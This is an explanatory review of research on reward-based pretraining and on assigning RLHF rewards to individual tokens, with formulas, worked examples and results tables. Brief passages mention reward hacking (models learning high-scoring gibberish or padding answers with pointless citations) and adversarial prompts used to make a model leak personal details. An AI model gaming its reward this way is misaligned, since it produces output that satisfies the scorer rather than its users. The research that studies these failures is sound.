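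To test late feedback, Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed 50% or 90% of ordinary pretraining and used the scores only for the remainder. On the privacy task, the detector found about 1.3 personal details per thousand characters when conditional training ran throughout, 1.8 when it covered the second half and 2.3 when it covered only the last tenth. The model trained with scores throughout also took ten rounds of increasingly adversarial prompts to leak as much as the late-trained model did after one round, though its leaks were still increasing after the tenth.

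These results support using feedback during pretraining, but they don't show that early feedback is better than late feedback. A model trained with scores throughout gets twice as many as one trained with them for half the time, and ten times as many as one trained with them for a tenth. The researchers conclude that the quantity of feedback matters. An experiment could separate quantity from timing by giving one model scores only in the first half of training and another only in the second half.

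The experiment also doesn't compare conditional training with RLHF, because the late feedback used the same supervised objectives. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because its results weren't competitive. They cite one later test on a far larger model, Google's PaLM 2, where marking only a fraction of the pretraining text gave good results on toxicity.

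### Imitating answers without the reasoning

Conditional training still teaches a model by imitation. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) regard imitation as the main obstacle to general intelligence, which they argue requires pretraining by reward. A model trained on sums such as 5 + 3 = 8 can reduce its loss by learning that an equals sign follows the second number, without learning to add. Worked steps would help, but people seldom write them down, so the researchers want to use reinforcement learning to make the model produce them.

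Han and colleagues take the board game Go as their precedent. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved through reinforcement learning, and its successor AlphaZero surpassed it without learning from any human games. Because the two programs differed in other ways, Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board. A program trained only by reward won every game against one that imitated the top 100 human players. It also beat imitators further trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, winning 66% of games when the penalty was weak and 92% when it was strong.

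The dependence on the KL penalty weakens the argument against imitation. The researchers accept that, without a penalty and with unlimited training, both programs could reach the same optimal play. They think language models can't be trained this way because reinforcement learning without a penalty makes them produce high-scoring gibberish. But three of the methods described below trained language models successfully without a KL penalty, so this doesn't always happen.

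Their language experiment used Qwen 1.5B, a small pretrained model, and multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. When the model first learned from questions paired with bare answers, its accuracy after reinforcement learning was 100% on the training questions but only 80% on new ones. It had learned to answer immediately, so reinforcement learning had no written steps to strengthen. This is good evidence against fine-tuning on bare answers but little evidence about pretraining, because both versions had already learned language by prediction.

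Han and colleagues also tested models from 2024 on simple tasks in two deliberately obscure programming languages. The models averaged 12% in one and 29% in the other, which the researchers interpret as a failure to transfer what the models had learned from prediction. OpenAI's o1 did far better than the rest in the harder language, though it too was first trained on prediction and only later with reinforcement learning.

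The researchers call reinforcement learning from scratch infeasible for natural language, because a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens gives too many sequences to search. They propose starting with logic games that use a small set of symbols, then keeping the network's middle layers and training new input and output layers for language. They acknowledge that skills learned in badly designed games might not transfer. A model would also need knowledge that the games don't contain, which they propose to store in an external memory. They concede that knowledge and reasoning may be hard to separate, since a decision such as whether to pour very hot coffee into a metal or porcelain cup uses both together.

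### Prediction as a kind of reward

The contrast between imitation and reward is less sharp in the mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that next-token prediction is itself a policy gradient if each token counts as a complete answer. Let $s$ be the text so far, $x$ the token that a person wrote next, and $r(a)$ the reward for choosing token $a$. The policy gradient is

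$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,r(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Now set $r(x)=1/\pi_\theta(x\mid s)$, treat it as a fixed number, and give every other token a reward of zero. Only the term for $x$ remains, and its probability cancels:

$$\pi_\theta(x\mid s)\,\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(x\mid s)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x\mid s)$$

This is the gradient of ordinary next-token prediction. Pretraining therefore already rewards the model for choosing the human's token, with a larger reward when the model gave that token a lower probability.

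If the reward for the right token were fixed at 1, the gradient would instead be $\pi_\theta(x\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x\mid s)$. For "kettle", which had a probability of 0.001, the push would be a thousandth as strong as in ordinary prediction. The model would also learn to put all its probability on the most common token, as in the example of the email endings.

Wu and colleagues changed the reward for the correct token to

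$$r(x)=\left(\frac{1}{\pi}\right)^{(1-\pi)^{b}}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for that token. With $b=0$ this is ordinary prediction. If $\pi=0.5$, the reward is 2 with $b=0$, 2.28 with $b=-0.25$ and 1.63 with $b=0.5$, so a negative $b$ makes the model more confident. They pretrained models with between 1 billion and 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and perplexity ended up at similar levels whichever reward they used. The more confident models did better in later reinforcement learning on mathematics, although one might expect a model with more varied output to find more solutions.

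### Rewarding correct guesses

In June 2025, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), which lets the model reason before it predicts. At a chosen position in a text, the model writes out its thoughts and then commits to a guess $\hat y$. The reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\hat y\text{ exactly matches the start of the human continuation}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

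The guess can be longer than one token, but it must stop where a token of the original text stops.

This method takes a lot of compute. The model makes eight attempts to predict the next token at each position, each with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. At 256 positions per update, the main run of 1,000 updates covered about 256,000 positions, roughly the number of tokens in a long novel, and needed about two million attempts. A smaller model was used to select positions where the next token was uncertain, to avoid wasting compute on obvious tokens.

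"Reinforcement Pre-Training" (RPT) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's answers, on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. On the hardest test positions, the model's next-token accuracy was 20.4% before RPT, when it chose its most probable token, and 23.8% after RPT, when it reasoned before predicting. On the easiest, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 45.1%.

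Before RPT, reasoning had reduced the model's accuracy to between 1% and 3%, so part of the training may have taught the model how to handle an unfamiliar task. Rewording the prompt alone raised the accuracy of an untrained model's guesses from 3% to 6%.

RPT also improved problem solving. The starting model scored 51.2% on questions with checkable answers, and RPT raised this to 56.3%. Further reinforcement learning raised the starting model's score to 52.7% and the RPT model's to 58.3%. When Dong and colleagues instead trained the starting model on the same mathematics text by ordinary prediction, its score fell to 10.7%. Such a steep fall suggests that the plain text disrupted the model's tendency to reason before answering, so this is a weak baseline. Dong and colleagues also didn't give the two methods equal amounts of compute.

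In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) at Tencent train the model to predict sentences instead of tokens. It predicts either the next sentence or a missing one, in which case it also sees the sentence that follows. A second language model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the original text and 0 if it doesn't. At first the judge required a match with exactly one sentence. That worked badly because some sentences hold a single formula and others a complete solution, so the team began to accept any prediction that matched the beginning of the following passage.

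The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. All had gone through ordinary pretraining and then fine-tuning on instructions so that they could attempt the task. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME competition.

The advantage on AIME narrowed from 6.6 points to 2.3 when Li and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to both versions. They measured the gains against the fine-tuned model and did not compare them with ordinary next-token prediction on the same text. The training data also included selected mathematics questions with answers, which may account for some of the improvement in mathematics.

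### Rewarding useful thoughts

A guess that narrowly misses earns nothing under either method, even if the reasoning was helpful. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, work mainly at the chip maker NVIDIA and reward the reasoning by how much it improves the prediction:

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x\mid s,c)-\log\bar p(x\mid s)$$

Here $c$ is the thought that the model writes after reading $s$, and $\bar p$ is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the model, which predicts without writing a thought first. A thought that raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a reward of 0.69, and one that lowers it to 0.1 gets −0.69. The reward, averaged over the tokens that people might write next, equals the reduction in next-token loss. It therefore doesn't encourage the model to put all its probability on the most common continuation, as a point for a correct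 guess would.

The average $\bar p$ has to lag slightly behind the model. If it kept up exactly, the two predictions would become too similar to provide a useful reward, and if it never changed, the comparison would soon be out of date.

The experiments used one random position in each document and, in the main setting, 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens. Training this way on 170 million tokens of text took as much computing as ordinary next-token prediction on 6 billion. The table gives average scores in mathematics and science for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All the additional training used the same collection of reasoning data.

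| Additional training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 34.2% |
| Prediction on the same amount of text | 170 million | 35.0% |
| Prediction with the same computing | 6 billion | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4% |

This test is much fairer than the others because the third row compares results with equal computing, and RLP still led by 5.3 points. RLP also reached 42.1% when trained on questions and answers taken from web pages.

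The same team applied RLP to a partly trained 12-billion-parameter model, Nemotron Nano, for 250 million tokens. Its average score was 61.3%, compared with 42.8% for a version that continued with ordinary pretraining. After both went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the RLP version scored 68.1% and the ordinary version 65.3%. Most of the early lead thus came from improvements that later training could also provide. On science questions with sampled answers, the ordinary version finished ahead, 66.9% to 64.8%.

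Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran RPT on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which hadn't learned to reason from another model's answers. After training on the same text, the model averaged 47.5% in mathematics with RPT and 49.6% with RLP, compared with 36.0% before training. RPT can therefore help an ordinary base model. But with equal compute on another dataset, RPT reached only 36.7%, compared with 46.0% for RLP. NVIDIA developed RLP and ran these comparisons itself, so independent replication would be useful.

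### Using a finished model as judge

RPT, RLP and the Tencent team's method all treat the human text as the right answer, however bad it is. Self-Improving Pretraining, which Meta introduced in January 2026, doesn't make that assumption. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) split the training text into a context and the 128 tokens that follow. An existing chatbot model can rewrite those tokens, and a judge compares the original, the rewrite and the new model's own attempts.

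When the goal is quality, the judge compares the candidates in pairs, and each candidate's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$r(y_k)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}\mathbf{1}[\text{the judge prefers }y_k\text{ to }y_j]$$

$K$ is the number of candidates, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. A candidate that wins 12 of its 15 comparisons earns 0.8. When the goal is factual accuracy, the judge also gives a candidate 1 if it contains no false statements, 0.5 if it possibly does and 0 if it definitely does. The new model then learns from the best and worst candidates through DPO, or imitates the best one.

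In the main experiments, the researchers continued training a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. They ran 2,000 updates, each with 256 contexts and 16 attempts per context, and generated about a billion tokens in total. Comparing every pair of attempts requires 120 judgements per context, or about 61 million in all, from a judge with 120 billion parameters.

When they trained for quality, the judge preferred the new model's text to the original Llama's 86.3% of the time. The same judge had supplied the rewards, using the same instructions, so the figure may partly reflect habits that suit this particular judge. On standard benchmarks, which are a more independent check, the average rose from 47.6% to 50.8%, while continued next-token prediction lowered it to 46.8%. Training for factual accuracy raised the average on factual tests from 42.3% to 57.6%.

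Tan and colleagues also started the same network from random weights, with one attempt per context. The next table gives the safety score and how often a judge preferred the model's text to the fully pretrained Llama's.

| Training from random weights | Preferred to Llama | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the original text | 1.3% | 85.2% |
| Prediction of the rewritten text | 1.6% | 96.7% |
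| Imitation of the judge's choice between original and rewrite | 5.3% | 96.4% |
| Imitation of the judge's choice between rewrite and own attempt | 32.4% | 97.5% |

Nearly all the gain in safety came from cleaner text, without any reward. The gain in quality, however, required both the model's own attempts and the judge. When the researchers continued training the pretrained Llama on its own attempts without a judge, it ended up producing safe but meaningless strings of words and symbols.

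### What the new methods replace

The table shows where the rewards come from, what each model had already learned, and how fairly the researchers compared their method with ordinary next-token prediction.

| Method | Source of the reward | Human judgement of text | Starting point | Comparison with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Classifier, detector or style checker | Only through the toxicity classifier | Random weights | Equal tokens, with scoring as an extra cost |
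| Reshaped prediction | Formula applied to the human's next token | None | Random weights | Equal tokens |
| RPT | Exact match with the human text | None | Model already trained to reason | Equal text, unequal computing |
| Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data | Match in meaning with the human text | None directly | Base model with instruction tuning | None on the same text |
| RLP | Better prediction of the human's next token | None | Base model or partly trained model | Equal computing in one experiment |
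| Self-Improving Pretraining | A finished model's verdict | Indirect, through the judge's own training | Pretrained model or random weights | Equal steps, with judging as an extra cost |

Most methods that move reward into pretraining leave out human approval. RPT, RLP and the Tencent method reward the model for predicting what a person wrote, whether the sentence is offensive or polite. They could make a model better at reasoning without making it any more helpful or honest, so they don't solve the problem of unlearning bad text. Conditional training and Self-Improving Pretraining address that problem, but they rely on a scorer that has already learned which text to prefer.

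The methods that started from random weights all still relied heavily on prediction. Conditional training predicts the original text along with its markers, and reshaped prediction changes only the strength of the updates. In Self-Improving Pretraining, the judge seldom chose the new model's own attempts at first, so the model mainly learned by imitating text from people or from the rewriter. The judge chose the model's own writing more often as the model improved.

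RPT and the Tencent method need a model that can already follow an instruction to think and then answer. RLP has a similar requirement, because a thought made of random tokens is unlikely to improve a prediction. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that RPT is misnamed because of this requirement and belongs in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and the final tuning. The paper's method uses reinforcement learning for a small set of selected tokens and ordinary prediction for the others, and adds the two losses. It also rewards the model for keeping its reasoning close to a length limit that shrinks during training.

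Even RLP's comparison with equal compute provides little evidence about the early stages of training. Before RLP began, Qwen3-1.7B-Base had finished pretraining and Nemotron Nano had been trained on 19.8 trillion tokens. By then a model has learned most of what is easy to predict, and a few billion more tokens are unlikely to change it much. The result supports using some of the last part of pretraining for reasoning. To justify replacing ordinary next-token prediction, RLP would have to outperform it with equal compute starting from random weights, when ordinary prediction improves fastest.

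RLP can provide a reward at every position in a document, so rewards for predicting human text are not sparse. But each thought, which may be 2,048 tokens long, receives only one score, and the update gives every token in it the same credit.

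## Does it matter that the reward arrives only at the end of an answer?

RLHF gives a finished answer one score that covers every token, as RLP does with a thought. Suppose a model writes an answer about aspirin in ten sentences of 20 tokens each, and one sentence gives a wrong dose. The reward model gives the answer a low score. In the simplest form of the policy gradient, that score lowers the probability of all 200 tokens, including the 180 in the nine good sentences.

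Only more samples can distinguish the wrong sentence from the good ones. Suppose the model includes each sentence in half of its answers, independently of the others, and an answer scores −1 with the wrong dose and 0 without it. The average score is −0.5, and the algorithm subtracts it from each score, so every answer has a weight of −0.5 or +0.5. The wrong sentence gets −0.5 each time it appears. A good sentence gets −0.5 about half the time and +0.5 the rest, so its weights cancel out in the long run but may not in the short run. After four appearances of each sentence, there is roughly a 44% chance that at least one of the nine good ones has also received −0.5 every time. After ten appearances, the chance is below 1%.

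Real training needs many more samples than this, because sentences seldom recur word for word and many features affect the score at once. But the average update points in the right direction. The problem with a single late score is noise, and researchers disagree about how much that noise slows training and whether anyone can easily remove it.

### Rewards for single tokens in standard RLHF

PPO, the algorithm that trained InstructGPT, treats each token as a separate action with its own reward. For token $t$ in an answer of $T$ tokens, the reward is

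$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\mathbf{1}[t=T]\,r(x,y)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The first term is the KL charge. With $\beta=0.02$, a token that has probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference model costs 0.014. The second term is the reward model's score, which is added only at the last token. The first 199 tokens of the aspirin answer therefore get nothing but KL charges, which, as Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contain no information about how to earn a better score.

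Training credits each token with the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, and a discount of 1% per token would give the first token of a 200-token answer about 14% of the final score. Lambert notes that RLHF usually has no discount, so every token gets the full score.

Two devices reduce the noise. One is the baseline, the expected score that the algorithm subtracts from each answer's score. It leaves the average update unchanged, because for any number $b$ that doesn't depend on the token chosen

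$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{y_t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average score of the other answers to the same prompt as the baseline for each answer. If four answers score 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, the baseline for the first is 0.2 and its weight is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

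The other device, a value function, can tell tokens apart. PPO trains an extra network to predict the final score from the text so far. Writing $s_t$ for the text before token $t$ and $V(s_t)$ for the prediction, the estimated contribution of a token is

$$A_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value function's prediction for the aspirin answer stays at 0.6 until the wrong dose, drops to −0.3 during that sentence and stays there, and the answer finally scores −0.4. Without the KL penalties, the tokens of the wrong sentence together get −0.9, the last token gets −0.1 and all the others get zero. An accurate value function would solve the credit assignment problem, but it has to learn from the same late scores, and according to Lambert there is no established best practice for training one from a language model.

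PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how much it relies on these predictions. At $\lambda=0$ it uses only the change in the prediction, as above. At $\lambda=1$ it uses the final score minus the prediction made before the token. Every token after the mistake then gets only −0.1, but every token before it gets $-0.4-0.6=-1.0$, so the earlier sentences are still heavily penalized for the mistake.

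### The whole answer as one action

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that this machinery solves a problem RLHF doesn't have, because only complete answers have true rewards. They propose treating the whole answer as one action taken in response to the prompt. Lambert describes standard RLHF in much the same way. Unlike in Go, where the opponent replies between moves, nothing happens between the tokens of an answer, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

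A token has no fixed value by itself. In "Do not exceed this dose", the value of "not" depends entirely on the words around it.

Ahmadian and colleagues also think the noise is less serious than is usually assumed. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, did badly in earlier work on language, but those models started from random or weak parameters. A model that has been through pretraining and fine-tuning puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. This makes its updates less erratic, so reducing the noise further with a value function isn't worth the systematic errors it introduces.

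They tested this on Llama models with 7 billion parameters, using Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. With $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, the reward was highest at 1 and fell steadily as $\lambda$ fell. PPO's limit on update size applied less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference. The basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across Llama and Pythia models and two datasets, the chatbot preferences and the Reddit summaries. RLOO did better than PPO, DPO and a method that imitates the best of several sampled answers, for every combination of model and dataset.

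These results show that PPO's estimates of token-level credit did more harm than good, but accurate estimates might still help. Calling the answer one action doesn't remove the difficulty of assigning credit, because the gradient still gives the good sentences and the wrong dose the same weight. The results also come from two tasks that call for fairly short answers.

### Longer answers

Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and forced the reviews into four length ranges, from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. Standard PPO became less stable as the reviews grew longer, and in many runs the model learned a good policy and then lost it. The runs that stayed stable did about as well as those with short reviews. When they divided the score evenly among the tokens, training remained stable at every length.

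An even split doesn't show which tokens were good, so the benefit must come from giving the reward earlier. This may help because the final score's direct weight on a token is multiplied by $\lambda$ for every token after it. With $\lambda=0.95$, the first token of a 25-token review gets 29% of the final score directly, and the first token of a 150-token review gets 0.05%. The rest has to come through the value function, which is inaccurate early in training.

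If that is the cause, setting $\lambda$ to 1, which Ahmadian and colleagues found best, might work as well as spreading the reward. Chan and colleagues didn't search widely for better settings and acknowledge that some might make standard RLHF fail less often. They compared their methods with PPO but not with whole-answer REINFORCE, so part of the apparent damage from sparse reward may come from a weakness of PPO.

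### Dividing the score by attention

Their main proposal, Attention Based Credit, aims the reward at particular tokens. A reward model is a transformer, a network in which each position combines information from the others using positive weights that add up to 1. These weights are called attention. The method takes the weights that the reward model's last layer gives to each token of the answer when it computes the score. It then splits the score in proportion:

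$$\hat r_t=m\,a_t\,r(x,y)+(1-m)\,\mathbf{1}[t=T]\,r(x,y)$$

Here $a_t$ is the attention on token $t$, rescaled so that the weights on the answer add up to 1, and $m$ is the share of the score redistributed. The KL penalties do not change.

Suppose the answer is "truly wonderful film", the score is 2.0 and the attention weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

| | truly | wonderful | film | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
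| Standard RLHF ($m=0$) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Half redistributed ($m=0.5$) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Fully redistributed ($m=1$) | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The method adds almost no computation, because the reward model computes its attention anyway. Its main defect is that attention is never negative, so all the tokens get a reward of the same sign. In the aspirin answer, the wrong dose might get the largest share of the penalty, but the correct sentences would still get some. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and note that an answer with good and bad parts tends to score near zero, which keeps the misplaced penalty small. The reward model and the policy must also split text into tokens the same way.

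### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards along the way can change what the model learns to do. If a developer pays 0.1 for every citation, the policy will learn to add pointless citations. Reward shaping is the practice of adding such rewards to speed up learning, and a theorem by Ng and colleagues gives a safe form for it. The extra reward for token $t$ has to be a difference,

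$$F_t=\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, is a number that depends only on the text so far. Over a whole answer the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\Phi(\text{finished answer})-\Phi(\text{prompt})$. If all finished answers have the same potential, every possible answer to a prompt gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. A citation bonus could meet this condition if training took the whole bonus back at the last token. It would then act only as an early hint.

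Chan and colleagues use the theorem to show that their method doesn't change which policy is best. A simpler argument is that the shares in the table add up to the original score, so each answer's total stays the same, and so does the policy with the highest average total. The method moves reward from the last token to earlier ones. Adding the shares to the original score instead would double the total and so halve the relative weight of the KL penalty.

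This guarantee does not fully apply to the training, because the theorem needs a potential that depends only on the text so far, whereas the attention weights and the score depend on the finished answer. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards, so under full redistribution "film" gets 0.2 even if replacing it with another word would have ruined the whole review. A late word that receives more attention also earns more, even if the score stays the same. The practical effect seems small, since in the film-review task the reward rose steadily as Chan and colleagues redistributed a larger part of the score.

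### Dividing the score by Shapley values

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, object that attention wasn't designed to measure responsibility, and that in their example it piles up on the final full stop. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit fairly among partners. The partners are the parts of the answer. Each part's share is the amount it adds to the score when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the parts could join:

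$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of all $N$ parts, $S$ is a group of parts without part $i$, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for an answer that contains only the parts in $S$.

Suppose the nine good sentences about aspirin score 1.0 on their own, the wrong dose scores −0.8 on its own, both together score −0.2 and an empty answer scores 0. If the good sentences come first, they raise the score by 1.0 and the wrong dose then lowers it by 1.2. If the wrong dose comes first, it lowers the score by 0.8 and the good sentences then raise it by 0.6. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions are +0.8 for the good sentences and −1.0 for the wrong dose, which sum to −0.2. Splitting the −0.2 according to attention would have given both a negative share.

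An exact calculation has to score every combination of parts, which for 20 parts means about a million calls to the reward model. SCAR reduces the computation by using phrases or whole sentences as parts when answers are long. It also considers only combinations that respect a grouping of neighbouring parts, so the computation grows with the square of the number of parts.

Both studies trained GPT-2 to write film reviews and OpenLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter open reproduction of Llama, to write chatbot replies. For the third task, summarizing Reddit posts, Chan and colleagues trained GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Cao and colleagues trained Pythia (1 billion). Chan and colleagues report the average reward during training, while Cao and colleagues report the reward on test prompts afterwards.

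| Study | Task | Score at the end | Score spread evenly | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Chan and colleagues | Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chan and colleagues | Chatbot replies | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Cao and colleagues | Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Cao and colleagues | Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Cao and colleagues | Chatbot replies | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

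The targeted methods had the highest reward each time, though the margins of error overlap for the summaries in the first study. Results for the even split were much less consistent. In the first study it hurt film reviews and provided most of the gain on chatbot replies. In the second it did the reverse, even though that study used the first one's code for both tasks. The two kinds of average may explain some of this difference, but the results don't justify concluding that early rewards help regardless of how they are divided.

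SCAR assumes that the reward model can score answers with pieces missing. In *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Zhang (2025) warns that scoring unfinished answers often gives inaccurate rewards, because such answers are unlike the texts on which the reward model was trained. Zhang, one of SCAR's developers, presents it as a solution, but SCAR fills the gaps with blank spaces, and reward models seldom see answers like that in training either. Cao and colleagues accept that the assumption that incomplete answers can be scored fails for programs that check only a final result, as in mathematics.

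### Scores for intermediate steps

Developers can collect a separate judgement for each step instead of dividing an existing score. Cao and colleagues cite two studies that did so, including *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Annotators marked parts of each answer, and the detailed rewards gave better results than a single score. These judgements would identify the wrong dose directly, but they take far more human work. Developers can also ask another language model to criticise each step, but the quality of the rewards then depends on the quality of its criticism.

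Even with a score for each step, the algorithm needs a rule for how much later scores count towards an earlier step. One method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt. Lambert explains that, with step scores, GRPO rescales them and gives the tokens in each step the sum of that step's score and all later ones. If three steps have rescaled scores of 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3, the tokens in the first step get −0.4, those in the second get −0.9 and those in the third get 0.3. The first step is penalised for the mistake in the second despite its own good score, though less than the second step is.

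### A better-informed copy as teacher

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, get a score for every token from the model being trained. The model first attempts a task, and a program reports whether it succeeded. The model then reads its attempt and the result, and writes two to five short notes on what went wrong and what to do differently. With these notes placed before the original prompt, it becomes the teacher. Without the notes, the same model writes a new answer as the student, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token:

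$$r_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid\text{notes},x,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the notes reduce it to 0.05, the token's reward is −2.3. If the notes make no difference, the reward is zero. The algorithm subtracts the average reward over the tokens and applies an update like PPO's. The finished model doesn't need the notes. Several 2026 training recipes use a similar signal to combine specialist models into one, with the specialists as teachers.

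Liu and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with SRPO scored 73.3% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 68.0% for GRPO with a single reward per answer and 70.0% when a 32-billion-parameter model was the teacher. SRPO used about a quarter as much computing as GRPO. The score was 65.8% when the model retried without notes, so the notes matter. But the competition has only 30 problems, so SRPO's 5.3-point lead over GRPO amounts to fewer than two problems.

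On longer tasks, SRPO solved 31.2% of a set of real software problems, 4.4 points more than Reflexion, which keeps such notes in the prompt and does no training.

A wrong diagnosis would penalise the wrong tokens. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the notes that failed to help had misidentified the cause. They describe the signal as guidance from hindsight, not an exact account of which step caused the failure. All their tasks had automatic checks, so they did not test the method with human preferences.

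### Answers that score almost alike

A reward can be hard to learn from even if its timing is no problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. They measure this by the reward variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

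where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. When the variance is small, the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues prove that it also can't grow quickly, so the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, with the variance averaged over the training prompts.

Suppose one reward model scores three equally likely answers 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the first model's scores have 2,500 times the variance, so the minimum training time is about 14 times as long with the second. In the extreme case, all 16 sampled answers fail and the sample has no variance. Spreading each answer's score over its tokens wouldn't help, because the totals would be just as close together.

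Multiplying the second model's scores by 50 would work for these three answers, but a reward model that gives fluent answers close scores may give gibberish a far lower one, and multiplication widens that gap too. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale to rule out differences in units. GRPO goes further and divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which enlarges small differences between good answers, along with any errors in those differences.

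The researchers trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO. A large reward model stood in for human judgement and provided the "true" reward. The researchers trained five reward models on its preferences, using different proportions of pairs written by the policy. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together.

| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
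|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, some learned reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The comparison covers only a few reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule.

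Variance without accuracy isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

### Faster training and better answers

Most of these experiments measure how quickly the reward rises, not how good the final answers are. Attention Based Credit needed fewer than half as many steps to match standard RLHF's best reward on film reviews. Chan and colleagues didn't expect a large gain in final performance, since the best policy is the same with both methods. Any gain has to come from getting closer to that policy within the training budget, or from avoiding getting stuck on a worse one. Their chatbot did show a gain, with an automatic judge preferring its replies to those of standard RLHF 69% of the time.

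SCAR's advantage looks smaller when another language model, rather than the reward model, judges the answers. On summaries, SCAR's reward was 2.75 points higher than that of standard RLHF. If every pair of summaries differed by that much, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that people prefer SCAR's 94% of the time. The other language model preferred SCAR's summaries 61% of the time and its chatbot replies 56% of the time. Against Attention Based Credit, it preferred SCAR's 60% and 55% of the time. SCAR's extra calls to the reward model also take time. When SCAR divided answers into single tokens, it earned less reward per hour of computing than Attention Based Credit did. With phrases it earned more, though that comparison used one run of each method.

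Faster early progress can also lead to a worse final result. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, the learned reward models that worked better than the true reward early in training stopped producing gains sooner, and the true reward could fall with longer training.

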